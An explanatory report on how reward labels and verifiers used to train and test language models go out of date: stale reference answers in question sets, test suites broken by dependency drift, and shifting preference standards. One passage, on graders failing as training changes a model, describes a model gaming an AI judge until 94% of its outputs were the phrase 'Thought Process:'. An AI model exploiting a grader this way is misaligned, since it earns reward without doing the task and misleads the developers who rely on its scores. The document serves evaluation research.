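# Verifiers and reward labels that expire as the world changes

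## What is a reward label, and how can it expire?

A reward label is a stored judgement that a training program uses to decide whether an AI model's output earns reward. It can be the reference answer to a question, a list of tests that code has to pass, or a record that somebody preferred one reply to another. Each judgement was made at a particular time, even if nobody recorded it. A label expires if it was right when it was stored but a later change in the world has made it wrong.

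The SelfAware test set, from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023), includes a question about which country has the largest population. Its reference answer is China, but the correct answer is now India. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Benchmarks Age* that a model that gives the up-to-date answer is marked wrong.

The label was probably already out of date when SelfAware was released in May 2023. In a United Nations brief, *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country*, Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth (2023) expected India's population to match mainland China's in April of that year. Yin and colleagues sampled the answerable questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, three question sets that date from 2016 to 2018, when China was still the correct answer.

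Developers use question sets of this kind both to test models and to train them. A bad label distorts the score in a test and changes the model in training.

### How a verdict changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The training program gives the model a question and collects several answers. A verifier, which is any procedure that decides whether an output earns reward, scores each answer, usually as 1 or 0. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

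A common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same question. Attempts that score above the average become more likely in future, and those that score below it become less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, none becomes more or less likely. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, trained a web-searching model this way, with 256 questions at each step and 16 attempts at each question. That makes 4,096 rewards per step, far too many for people to check.

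When a program can compute the verdict by itself, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to find the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the model's response and $r$ is the reward, 0 or 1. The second term penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The model learns which answers are good only through $r$.

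Calling a reward "verifiable" means only that the check is mechanical. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a reward that depends on the question, the response and a stored reference, but not on the date. If the question asks for the most populous country and the stored reference is China, an attempt that answers China earns 1 and one that answers India earns 0 now, just as in 2018, so training pushes the model towards the old answer. A single expired label can therefore produce both false negatives, where a correct output is refused reward, and false positives, where an incorrect output receives it.

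### Four kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier checks whether an answer matches a stored one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a search agent, Search-R1, that is rewarded for exactly matching the stored answers in the question sets HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Exact matching is strict, so other developers, including Zheng and colleagues, score the overlap in words instead. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that word overlap can misscore answers. "56,000" scored zero against a reference of "56000", while a birth date of June 16, 1909 scored 0.67 out of 1 against a reference of June 16, 1911.

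Answer matching is also the clearest case of old labels being used to grade answers drawn from newer information. The DeepResearcher model searched the live web in 2025, but its reward came from question sets published between 2017 and 2020. To avoid this problem, Zheng and colleagues removed time-sensitive questions, those whose correct answer can change, before training. Their example was "Who is the current CEO of Apple?"

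For code, the verifier is a test suite, which runs the program and checks what happens. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this method on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and counts a program as correct if it passes every test case that comes with the problem. The tests are the stored part of the verifier, but they need an environment to run in. A realistic program has dependencies, which are outside software that the program and its tests need in order to start.

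An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. In the same paper, the judge is a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and replies yes or no. Wan and colleagues found that rewards from an inexpensive judge trained a much better search agent than word overlap did. A judge allows more variation in wording, so it can accept "Trojans" where the reference is "the Trojan side". But it still grades against the stored answer, so if the reference is China, a judge that follows its instructions will mark India wrong.

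The last kind is a reward model, which developers train on preference data (records of which of two responses a person or another model preferred) until it can give any new response a numerical score. It has no stored answer to consult. Reward models are used in the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes RLHF, which trains against a scalar reward model, from RLVR, which trains against a verifier that has a reference answer. This difference affects how outdated labels can be fixed. Someone who notices that a reference answer is out of date can correct that one entry, but old preferences are spread through a reward model's weights, and changing them generally means training it again.

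### A definition of expiry

Write $y^*(x,t)$ for the correct answer to question $x$ at time $t$. Somebody labels the question at time $t_0$ and stores $y^*(x,t_0)$. The label has expired at a later time $t$ if

$$y^*(x,t) \neq y^*(x,t_0)$$

The period around $t_0$ during which the stored answer stays correct is the label's validity interval.

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same mathematics to study what models remember. It covers 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. Each fact has a timeline in which one holder is the right answer from the day they take over until the day their successor does. A fact has "drifted" for a given model when the answer at the end of the model's training data differs from the answer today. Replacing that cut-off with the labelling date gives the definition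 above. A model and a label can therefore go out of date together. If a model's training data end in 2022 and it answers China, an old label will give it full reward, and nothing in the reward will show that the answer is out of date.

The label on a time-sensitive question may still be correct, and how soon it is likely to expire varies widely. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from answers likely to change within an hour to answers that should never change. The chemical symbol for gold is permanent, while the president of the United States changes every few years. For 1,121 of the questions, how often the answer changes depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games but not at all between them. The classes are estimates assigned by a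 language model, and they matched human judgement on 76% of a sample of 240 questions.

Whether a label can expire depends largely on whether the question includes its as-of date, the date to which it refers. The answer to "Who runs the Bank of England?" changes every few years, but the answer to "Who ran the Bank of England in 2014?" is Mark Carney whatever the value of $t$.

An expired label can become correct again. A label from 2018 for "Who is the president of the United States?" was right until January 2021, wrong for the next four years, and right again from January 2025. Even experts sometimes can't tell exactly when a label expires. The UN brief put India's population at 1,425,775,850 when it passed China's, but India had held no census since 2011, and Hertog and colleagues warned that the date was approximate and subject to revision. For a few months around April 2023, nobody could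 have said with confidence whether the label "China" was still correct.

### The fact, the machinery and the standard

The population label expired because a fact changed. Labels that name office-holders expire in the same way, with less ambiguity. John Ternus took over from Tim Cook as chief executive of Apple on 1 September 2026, as reported in ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). Cook had held the post for 15 years, and a stored answer of "Tim Cook" became wrong that day. Zheng and colleagues had used the question of who runs Apple as their example of what to leave out, although the label was still correct in 2025. Their filter doesn't need to forecast when an answer will change, but it discards labels that are still correct.

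A label can also fail because the software that does the checking has changed. SWE-bench is a coding test built from 2,294 real problem reports in 12 open-source projects, and a model succeeds if its repair makes the project's own tests pass. Each problem needs the code and its dependencies roughly as they were at the time. If somebody rebuilds one of these environments years later, the installer might fetch a newer version of a library in which a function has been renamed. A correct repair would then fail tests it used to pass, even though the bug and its fix are the same. The research group Epoch AI published ready-made images of 2,290 of the environments so that others don't have to rebuild them, but it could not build the other four.

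A label can also expire because the standard for a good reply changes, even if the facts and the software stay the same. Suppose a company tells its raters to prefer replies that open with a safety warning, then two years later decides the warnings are a nuisance and tells raters to prefer replies without them. The replies are as accurate as they were, but the old labels still rank those with warnings higher, and a reward model trained on these labels will keep giving them higher scores.

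The definition covers all of these if "correct answer" is read broadly enough. For a coding task, $y^*(x,t)$ is the list of tests that a correct program passes in the environment available at time $t$. For a pair of replies, it is the reply that ranks higher under the standard in force at $t$. This broad reading creates a problem for preferences, because people disagree about which standard is in force, and a change of raters can look like a change of standard.

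### Bad verdicts with other causes

Many labels were wrong from the start, meaning the stored answer already differed from $y^*(x,t_0)$ when it was stored. Wan and colleagues had a strong language model screen their training questions, and it removed 62% of the original set as low quality. The most common faults were garbled or ambiguous questions, incomplete lists of acceptable answers, and plain errors. One question asked where in Thailand the film *The Beach* was shot, and the only accepted answer was Koh Phi Phi, though the crew had also filmed in Phuket and Bangkok. Updating the label to reflect later events would not fix it, because the answer was already incomplete when the film came out.

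It is hard to tell afterwards whether a label expired or was wrong from the start. Jiang and colleagues compared stored answers with current ones in five popular question sets and found that at least 24% of the time-sensitive answers in each set did not match. A mismatch shows that a label is wrong now, but showing that it expired also requires evidence that it was once right, which few question sets keep.

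Contamination is a different problem from label expiry, though people often call a contaminated test "outdated" too. A test is contaminated when its questions have leaked into a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it should have to work out. The labels may still be correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems whose answers will not change. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's score on that test is therefore suspect, even though the reference answers are no less accurate than before.

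Zheng and colleagues treated the two problems separately. They first removed time-sensitive questions. For each remaining question, they sampled ten answers from the untrained model, without web search, and dropped the question if any of the ten contained the stored answer. The order matters because this contamination check can keep a question whose label has expired. Suppose the first filter misses a question whose stored answer is China but whose correct answer is now India. If the model answers India all ten times, the check keeps the question as one the model cannot yet answer, and training on it would reward a false answer.

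A grader can also fail when the world hasn't changed, because training has changed the model. Developers build and test a verifier on the outputs that models produce at the time. Later in training, the model produces different outputs, and some of them may earn reward by accident. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which an AI judge was prone to approve phrases that merely introduce an argument, and 94% of the model's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". Refreshing the reference answers would not have prevented this. To tell this failure from expiry, developers can take the responses on which they first tested the grader and mark them again today. If the label has expired, some of the original verdicts will now be wrong as well. If the change in the model's outputs caused the failure, the original verdicts will still be correct and only verdicts on the new outputs will be wrong.

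## How many reference answers about facts have gone out of date?

In five question sets that are still widely used, roughly 3% of the stored answers differ from what a web search returned in July 2025. The share is low because the answers to most of the questions cannot change. Among the time-sensitive questions, about a third of the stored answers differ, possibly more.

These figures and the example of China and India come from Jiang and colleagues. Earlier researchers had dealt with changing answers by building new question sets designed for regular updates. Kasai and colleagues published RealTime QA in 2023, and Vu and colleagues published FreshQA in 2024. But the older, static sets stayed in use. Natural Questions and TruthfulQA were each cited more than 1,000 times in 2024, and nobody had counted how many of their answers were still correct.

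### How the count worked

The other three sets are TriviaQA, BoolQ and SelfAware, and the five together hold 25,705 questions. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, first picked out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable factual answer that could change. It classified each question three times and flagged about 1,935 by majority vote.

Three annotators checked 150 questions by hand. The model was right on 90% of them and missed none of the time-sensitive ones, so all its mistakes were questions it wrongly flagged as time-sensitive. The published figures imply that about one in six of the questions it flagged in this sample had an answer that cannot change.

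On 18 and 19 July 2025, a program searched the web for the current answer to every flagged question. It tried Wikipedia first, which was enough for 22.3% of them. For the rest, it split each question into two to four smaller ones, ran Google searches, listed the relevant facts and asked Qwen2.5-14B whether they were sufficient. If the facts weren't sufficient, it searched again, up to 15 times.

Eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024 then answered the same questions: four Llama models, two Qwen2.5 models, Ministral-8B and GPT-4o-mini. A language model compared the stored answer, the web answer and each model's answer in pairs, and decided whether the answers in each pair stated the same fact. Human checkers found 97% of these decisions correct.

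### One question, three scores

For question $i$, let $y_i$ be the stored answer, $w_i$ the answer from the web search and $m_i$ the model's answer. $N$ is the number of time-sensitive questions in the set, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The Dataset Drift Score is the share of stored answers that differ from the web answer:

$$\mathrm{DDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq w_i]$$

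The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the web answer and is marked wrong for it:

$$\mathrm{EMR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[m_i = w_i \ \text{and}\ m_i \neq y_i]$$

The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's accuracy against the web answers minus its accuracy against the stored ones:

$$\mathrm{TAG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\mathbb{1}[m_i = w_i] - \mathbb{1}[m_i = y_i]\big)$$

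For the question about the most populous country, the stored answer is China and the web answer is India. The question's contribution to each sum depends on the model's reply:

| Model's answer | Drift | Misleading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| China | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brazil | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Drift is the same in every row because it compares only the stored answer with the web. The misleading rate counts false negatives. None of the three scores counts false positives, such as marking a model correct for answering China, but these can be calculated from the published accuracies. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, grading against the stored answers marked Llama-3.1-8B wrong for a current answer 7.6% of the time and correct for an outdated one 20% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, false negatives were more common, at 24%, than false positives, at 11%.

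### A third of a small share

| Question set | Year | Questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Share of whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 251 | 37.05% | 0.82% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 450 | 63.78% | 8.77% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 798 | 24.19% | 2.46% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 160 | 36.88% | 7.22% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 276 | 28.26% | 3.15% |

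Each drift score is a share of a dataset's time-sensitive questions, not of the whole set. TriviaQA's 37% is 93 questions, out of 11,313 in the whole set. A reviewer calculated the whole-set shares in the last column and objected that the paper had left them out. In their published reply, Jiang and colleagues argued that the whole-set figure understates the bias, because outdated labels only do harm on time-sensitive questions.

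People comparing models by their overall TriviaQA scores can ignore an error of under 1%, but anyone building a training set from questions about current events needs the drift score, because nearly all of those questions will be time-sensitive.

Outdated labels lowered GPT-4o-mini's overall score by about 4.5 points on TruthfulQA, but only 0.4 points on TriviaQA. They can also change which model appears better. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama-3.1-8B beats Qwen2.5-14B by 70% to 59% when graded against the stored answers, but Qwen wins by 64% to 58% when they are graded against the web answers.

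### Two scores that don't add up

BoolQ's drift score is hard to believe. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so if 64% of the labels were wrong, reversing every label would make the dataset more accurate.

The paper's other results rule out that drift score for BoolQ. GPT-4o-mini matched the web answer on 77.78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, including 17.11% where it didn't match the stored answer, so it matched both on 60.67%. The stored and web answers must agree on those questions, which means at most 39.33% of the labels can have drifted. GPT-4o-mini matched only the stored answer on another 12.66%. The two answers must differ wherever it matched only one of them, which is 29.77% of questions. BoolQ's true drift score is therefore between about 30% and 39%.

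The same arithmetic shows that the published score for Natural Questions, 24.19%, is too low, because at least 35% of its time-sensitive labels must differ from the web answer. The 3% error rate in comparing answers is too small to explain either discrepancy. The most likely cause is a copying error, since 63.78% and 24.19% are also Qwen2.5-14B's accuracies against the web answers on these two sets. Using these limits, the outdated share of the whole set is 4% to 5% for BoolQ and at least 3.6% for Natural Questions.

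The scores for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA pass this check, and SelfAware's misses by about one percentage point.

### How good were the web answers?

All the drift scores depend on the search having found the right answer. Three annotators reviewed 105 search results and judged 89.52% of them accurate. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jiang and colleagues say in one place that the annotators judged whether an answer was factually correct, and in another that they judged whether it reflected the evidence the search had found. These differ because an answer can faithfully reflect a web page that is out of date.

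The search program's instructions made it more likely that an expired label would pass as current. They told the model to accept evidence that was "not the most recent", and to reject old material only if it was irrelevant or more than a decade out of date without saying so. If the program found a page as old as the label, the two would agree, and the drift score would be too low.

Other mistakes raise the score. A wrong answer from the search usually differs from the stored one, so the label counts as outdated. If all the search errors had this effect, correcting for them would lower TriviaQA's drift from 37% to about 27%. The score also includes labels that were wrong or incomplete from the start.

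The area chair's summary of the reviews listed heavy use of language models with limited human checking among the paper's weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues replied that people had checked a sample at every stage. That is true, but the samples were small and each stage added errors.

The choice of models is another limitation. Seven of the eight have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none is newer than September 2024. This doesn't directly affect the drift scores, but it does affect the misleading rates, because a model that knows more about 2025 would give more current answers and lose more marks for them. Jiang and colleagues found some sign of this in the Qwen2.5 family, where the larger models agreed more with the web and less with the stored answers.

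### Old passages alongside old answers

Each BoolQ question comes with a passage that supports the stored answer. Jiang and colleagues asked the questions first without the passages and then with them. Adding the passages made models that had given the current answer switch to the old one. GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap fell from +4.4 points to −14.9, and Ministral-8B's from +4.9 to −15.8. The gap fell for seven of the eight models. The other, Llama-2-7B, favoured the stored answers with or without the passages.

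BoolQ is a reading test, so a model that answers from an outdated passage is doing the task as intended, although the paper treats this as outdated text misleading the models. The passage implicitly sets the date for the question, and the label still matches what the passage says. The label expires if a developer removes the passage or uses the question to teach a model about the present.

The example that Jiang and colleagues gave their reviewers shows how hard it is to tell an expired label from one that was always wrong. The question is whether viewers have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service, and the stored answer is yes. Viewers can now watch free with adverts or pay £5.99 a month to avoid them. But the old passage already describes the subscription, ITV Hub+, as a way to watch without adverts, which suggests that the basic service was free then too and the label was wrong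 from the start.

### Does age explain the drift?

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a dataset's age explains at least part of its drift. They describe BoolQ as relatively old and attribute SelfAware's lower score to its being recent. The published scores don't fit this explanation well. BoolQ is two years newer than TriviaQA but drifts far more, and Natural Questions came out within two months of BoolQ but drifts far less. SelfAware also took its answerable questions from older datasets, so it isn't really recent.

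Correcting BoolQ's score removes most of the contrast between it and the other sets. Four of the sets then fall between 28% and 39%, and Natural Questions is at 35% or higher. There is still no clear trend between 2017 and 2023.

A simple model shows how much else must be involved. Suppose that every label was right on release, that answers change at random at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per year, and that they never change back. The share of labels that have expired after $a$ years is then

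$$1 - e^{-\lambda a}$$

The share of outdated answers in TriviaQA reached 37% in eight years, which gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.06, or one change per answer every 17 years. TruthfulQA reached the same share in just over three years, so its answers would have to change about two and a half times as fast. Some of that difference could be due to chance, since TruthfulQA has only 160 time-sensitive questions, or to labels that were wrong on release. But the mix of questions probably matters more than the age of the set. A label for this month's inflation rate expires within weeks and can't expire again, while a label for the longest-serving monarch may last for decades.

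### When "unsolved" stops being true

A reference answer that calls a mathematical problem unsolved goes out of date when someone solves it, and several such statements expired in 2026. Jiang and colleagues told a reviewer that mathematics does not drift, which is true of mathematical truths, although what people have proved does change.

*Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that on Sunday 19 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. A reference answer of "unsolved" would have gone out of date then, after being correct for 87 years. A couple of days later, Cook, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, described asking Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample.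 Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem remained open. A grader using a reference answer from before July would have marked that reply correct.

The Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859, stayed open until November. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described it as unsolved and reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it. The mathematician Levent Alpöge then proved it, working with Claude. On 20 November, Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reported that Alpöge had announced the result along with millions of lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A label of "unsolved" written in August therefore went out of date in little more than three months.

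The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a complex, separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. A linear operator is a rule that transforms the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. On 2 December Anthropic published a proof by Claude that the answer is no, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). The proof constructs an operator with no such subspace. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-readable version of the proof, ran it through three separate proof checkers and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

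At least one stored task assumed the opposite answer. Google DeepMind's *Invariant Subspace Problem* is an entry in *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of open problems written in a form that a proof checker can read. In a copy from March 2026, the task is to prove that every such operator has an invariant subspace. An AI system given this task would fail every time, and the proof checker would be right to reject each attempt. The entry correctly listed the problem as open in March, when nobody knew the statement was false, but that status has since expired.

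Updating such labels too early is also a risk. In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes. Somebody found a gap within days, and the two withdrew the paper. Per Enflo posted another argument for yes in 2023, but other mathematicians never confirmed it. Changing the label to "solved" after either announcement would have made a correct label wrong. Even the true expiry date is debatable, because Matemáticas y sus fronteras gives 14 November as the day Claude found the proof, and only people inside Anthropic knew the problem was solved for the next 18 days.

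### A question set that held up

A question set can remain usable even when its subject changes fast. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied FreshStack, which tests whether a search system can find the documents needed to answer a technical question. They took 203 questions that programmers had asked about LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models. They compared the October 2024 and October 2025 versions of the code and documentation in ten related online repositories.

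The number of documents in LangChain's own repository fell by 67% in that year, from 11,037 to 3,628, yet 202 of the 203 questions still had the support they needed. Kuissi and colleagues tested this with the 640 key facts that GPT-4o had earlier extracted from the questions and their accepted answers. An AI judge looked for documents in the 2025 collection that supported each fact, and found them for all but one.

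Much of the material had appeared in other repositories. LangChain's repository supplied 51% of the supporting documents in 2024 and 25% a year later, while other projects, such as LlamaIndex, supplied more than before. For one question about a failed import, the number of supporting documents rose from 12 to 26, spread over six repositories.

The ranking of search systems changed little on most measures. Kuissi and colleagues tested 14 systems on both collections and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of systems keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. For the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 50 results, τ was 0.978, meaning one of the 91 pairs swapped. For the share of key facts that the top 20 results covered, τ was only 0.692, meaning 14 pairs swapped.

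These results are compatible with the drift in the older question sets because the two studies measured different things. Jiang and colleagues compared old answers with current ones. Kuissi and colleagues used an easier test, checking whether the facts behind an old answer still had support somewhere. A document about LlamaIndex may support a key fact without helping someone whose LangChain import has failed. Kuissi and colleagues also covered only one library over one year.

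The questions were still usable after a year, but Kuissi and colleagues had to replace the old relevance labels, which record which documents support which facts. The AI judge made new ones for the 2025 collection. In 2024, about half of the labels for supporting documents pointed to documents in LangChain's repository, which then lost two-thirds of its documents. With the old labels, a search system that found the same information in its new location could have been marked wrong.

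## What happens to test suites when software libraries change?

When a software library changes, a test suite can start to fail correct code even though nobody has edited the tests. How often this happens depends on how much of the surrounding software is frozen. In one large collection of old bugs, 63% stopped working at least once within 13 months, mostly because of dependencies. In a set of coding tasks with stored and maintained environments, replacing those environments with ones rebuilt about a year later changed fewer than 1% of the verdicts.

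However, freezing can make a grader reject correct solutions that need software that wasn't stored, and it keeps rewarding code written for old versions of libraries.

### How graders mark a coding task

SWE-bench makes each task from a repair that a project's developers accepted. The model gets the problem report and the project's code as it stood just before the repair, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The model works inside a container, an isolated environment that starts from a stored image of the operating system's files, the dependencies and the code.

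The grader applies the patch and runs two lists of tests. The tests on the first list, $F$, failed before the developers' repair and passed after it. Those on the second list, $P$, passed both before and after, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch $p$ in an environment $E$ earns

$$r(p,E)=\prod_{j\,\in\,F\cup P}\mathbb{1}[\text{test } j \text{ passes with } p \text{ in } E]$$

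The stored label consists of the two lists, but the reward also depends on $E$. Because the reward is a product, one wrongly failing test changes it from 1 to 0. Suppose a task has 200 required tests and each has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking during a year. If the breakages are independent, the chance that the task will be rejecting correct patches by the end of the year is $1-0.999^{200}$, or about 18%.

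Developers use the same design for training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Poolside, a company that builds coding models, made tasks from about 236,000 code changes in public repositories. Poolside kept a task only if its tests passed with the original change, which serves as the reference solution, and failed without it. After further filters for quality and popularity, 30,000 to 60,000 tasks remained. In reinforcement learning, each task's tests determine the reward.

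Poolside also dropped the tasks that its starting model always solved or never solved. This filter removes any test suite that already fails every patch, which would have taught the model little anyway. It can't remove a suite that breaks later, and it may keep one that fails only some correct patches.

### What an unpinned build installs

A build script normally creates the environment. Epoch AI's example is task 13371 from Django, a framework for building websites. The script sets up Python 3.6, then uses pip, Python's package installer, to install `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, `argon2-cffi >= 16.1.0` and a long list of other libraries. It then downloads Django and resets it to the exact version that had the bug.

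Django's own code is therefore the same in every build, but its dependencies may differ. The `>=` accepts asgiref 3.3.2 or any later version, and pip normally installs the newest release that fits the other requirements. Someone who ran the script when 3.3.2 was the newest release got a different version from someone who ran it after the next release. If the two versions behave differently, some of the tests in $P$ may fail whatever the patch does.

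The fixed version of Python limits this drift. Libraries eventually stop supporting Python 3.6, and from then on pip keeps choosing the last release that works with it. But the scripts for many tasks on Matplotlib, a plotting library, also upgrade the operating system's packages to the newest versions available on the day of the build.

Pinning means fixing the exact version of every dependency, so that `asgiref >= 3.3.2` becomes `asgiref == 3.3.2`. A pinned script still fails if the server no longer offers that version. A stored image avoids this problem because it already contains the installed files.

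Even a container image can change if developers request it by name. SWE-bench's maintainers publish images under the tag "latest", and Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) recorded in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* that new uploads in August 2026 had replaced all 200 images they checked. To get the same image every time, a developer has to request it by its digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents.

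Old environments also need old tools, whose settings may have changed meaning. Epoch AI's engineer set `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR=1` to turn off pip's download cache, as modern documentation recommends, and some builds crashed. The oldest tasks date from 2015 and use a version of pip that crashes when this variable is 1 and turns off the cache when it is 0.

### Ways for a suite to break

- A newer version of a library removes or renames something the code uses. In Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers, a line that imports `HGate` from `qiskit.extensions` fails from version 1.0 onwards because the module has gone. Ohto, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reproducibility of Quantum Software Defect Datasets*, give this example.
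- Somebody withdraws a package or moves it to another address. The build then stops before any test can run. Epoch AI expects this to become more common as SWE-bench's tasks age.
- A test depends on an outside service. One SWE-bench task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, needs a page on w3.org that now refuses the request, according to Poolside. Eight tasks from the Requests library call httpbin.org, which sometimes returns errors under heavy load. Tasks that take place entirely on live websites are even more exposed.
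- A secure connection fails. An installer that finds an expired certificate can't confirm the server's identity, so it refuses to download anything. Changes in security protocols can have the same effect.
- A test contains a date. Suppose a test creates a subscription that ends on 31 December 2025 and checks that it is still active. It passes until then and fails afterwards. Pinning every library won't help unless the developers also set the container's clock back.

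These failures produce an error message, but a changed dependency can also alter a program's behaviour while every test still passes, so the tests give false positives. In September 2026 Spotify reported that an automated upgrade had passed its safety checks and then failed for users, as Luo, He and colleagues (2026) recount in *Update from Hell*.

In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) tested how often a project's own checks catch such changes by making small alterations to published research code, such as changing a random seed or turning `==` into `>=` in a list of dependencies. The checks caught 2 of the 23 alterations that made a real difference to the set-up. Many of these checks only confirm that a program runs to the end, so a proper test suite may catch more.

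### Old software that no longer runs

Researchers who study software bugs met this problem before AI developers did. *BugSwarm* (2019) presented 3,091 failures and their fixes from Java and Python projects, each packed in a container, and described them as "durably reproducible". Zhu and colleagues later ran the collection repeatedly over 13 months. Ohto and colleagues report that 62.6% of the items failed to reproduce at least once, and that dependencies caused 93.9% of failures across the datasets in the study. In some cases Maven, a tool that builds Java projects, could not open a secure connection, and in others a plug-in was no longer available.

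A container offers little protection if the build inside it still downloads software. The survey *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025) names inaccessible dependencies as the main reason that stored bugs can no longer be reproduced, and recommends keeping copies of those dependencies. *BUMP* (2024) keeps such copies for 571 dependency updates that broke 153 Java projects. For each update, it stores one image of the project from before the update, when the build worked, and one from after.

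The damage to BugSwarm was often temporary. Only 15.3% of its items broke more than once, and Zhu and colleagues found that updating dependencies repaired 93.9% of broken items without changing the code. Some collections also break much less. In Defects4J, the best one they studied, 96.9% of the bugs still reproduced.

Ohto and colleagues found more lasting damage in Bugs4Q, a set of bugs in Qiskit programs. They tested 37 of the bugs on 21 versions of the library, from May 2022 to April 2026. On each version, they ran the buggy program and the fixed one 30 times, because quantum programs give partly random results. A bug counted as reproduced only if the buggy program failed and the fixed one passed every time.

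On the 2022 version, 75.7% of the bugs passed that test, and 62.2% passed a stricter one that also checked how the buggy program failed. On the 2026 version, only 16.2% passed either test. Most of the loss came when Qiskit moved to version 1.0, and no bug that stopped reproducing did so again in a later version. Almost half of the failures came from import lines that named missing modules, and another third from calls to functions that Qiskit had removed or changed.

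This measures the effect of installing the current library. Someone who kept the 2022 version would still be able to reproduce most of the bugs. Bugs4Q does not record the exact library versions its creators used, which may be one reason a quarter of the bugs failed to reproduce even on the oldest version tested.

Ohto and colleagues then updated the programs by hand for the 2026 version, and the share that passed the looser test rose to 78.4%. Fifteen bugs still failed the strictest test, ten of them because the library now behaves differently. In one, the original programmer had left out a mathematical step that the new version of Qiskit performs automatically. The omission no longer causes a failure, so no repair to the test can reproduce the bug.

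### Repairs to current benchmarks

The tests that companies use to compare AI models decay in the same way. Terminal-Bench 2.0, released in 2025, consists of tasks that a model completes by typing commands. By May 2026, Poolside had repaired nine of these tasks, including `crack-7z-hash`, `dna-assembly` and `kv-store-grpc`, because of what it calls dependency drift. The outside software these tasks rely on had changed and no longer matched what the original build required. For another seven tasks, Poolside stored its own copies of all outside software, mainly because running many tests at once exceeded the download limits of public servers.

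Poolside also pinned three random-number libraries for a task from Tokio, a library in the Rust programming language. Pinning could not fix a second Tokio task, because its test depended on the kernel, the core of the operating system. A container image stores libraries but uses the host machine's kernel. Poolside's kernel did not handle a dropped network connection the way the test required, so the test failed on correct code.

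Pinning a library to a specific version can itself cause test failures. One SWE-bench image pinned the packaging tool setuptools to version 68.0.0, which printed a warning that made the grader fail the task. Poolside replaced it with version 58.0.0.

Reference solutions can fail too. Poolside found that even the developers' own repair for `django-10097` fails the tests, because of an error while the suite clears away its database. Ding and colleagues graded seven archived patches for that task on two machines, and all seven passed every run on the first and failed every run on the second. They did not find the reason, but the difference between machines suggests a cause other than decay over time, so the failure is not clear evidence of an expired label.

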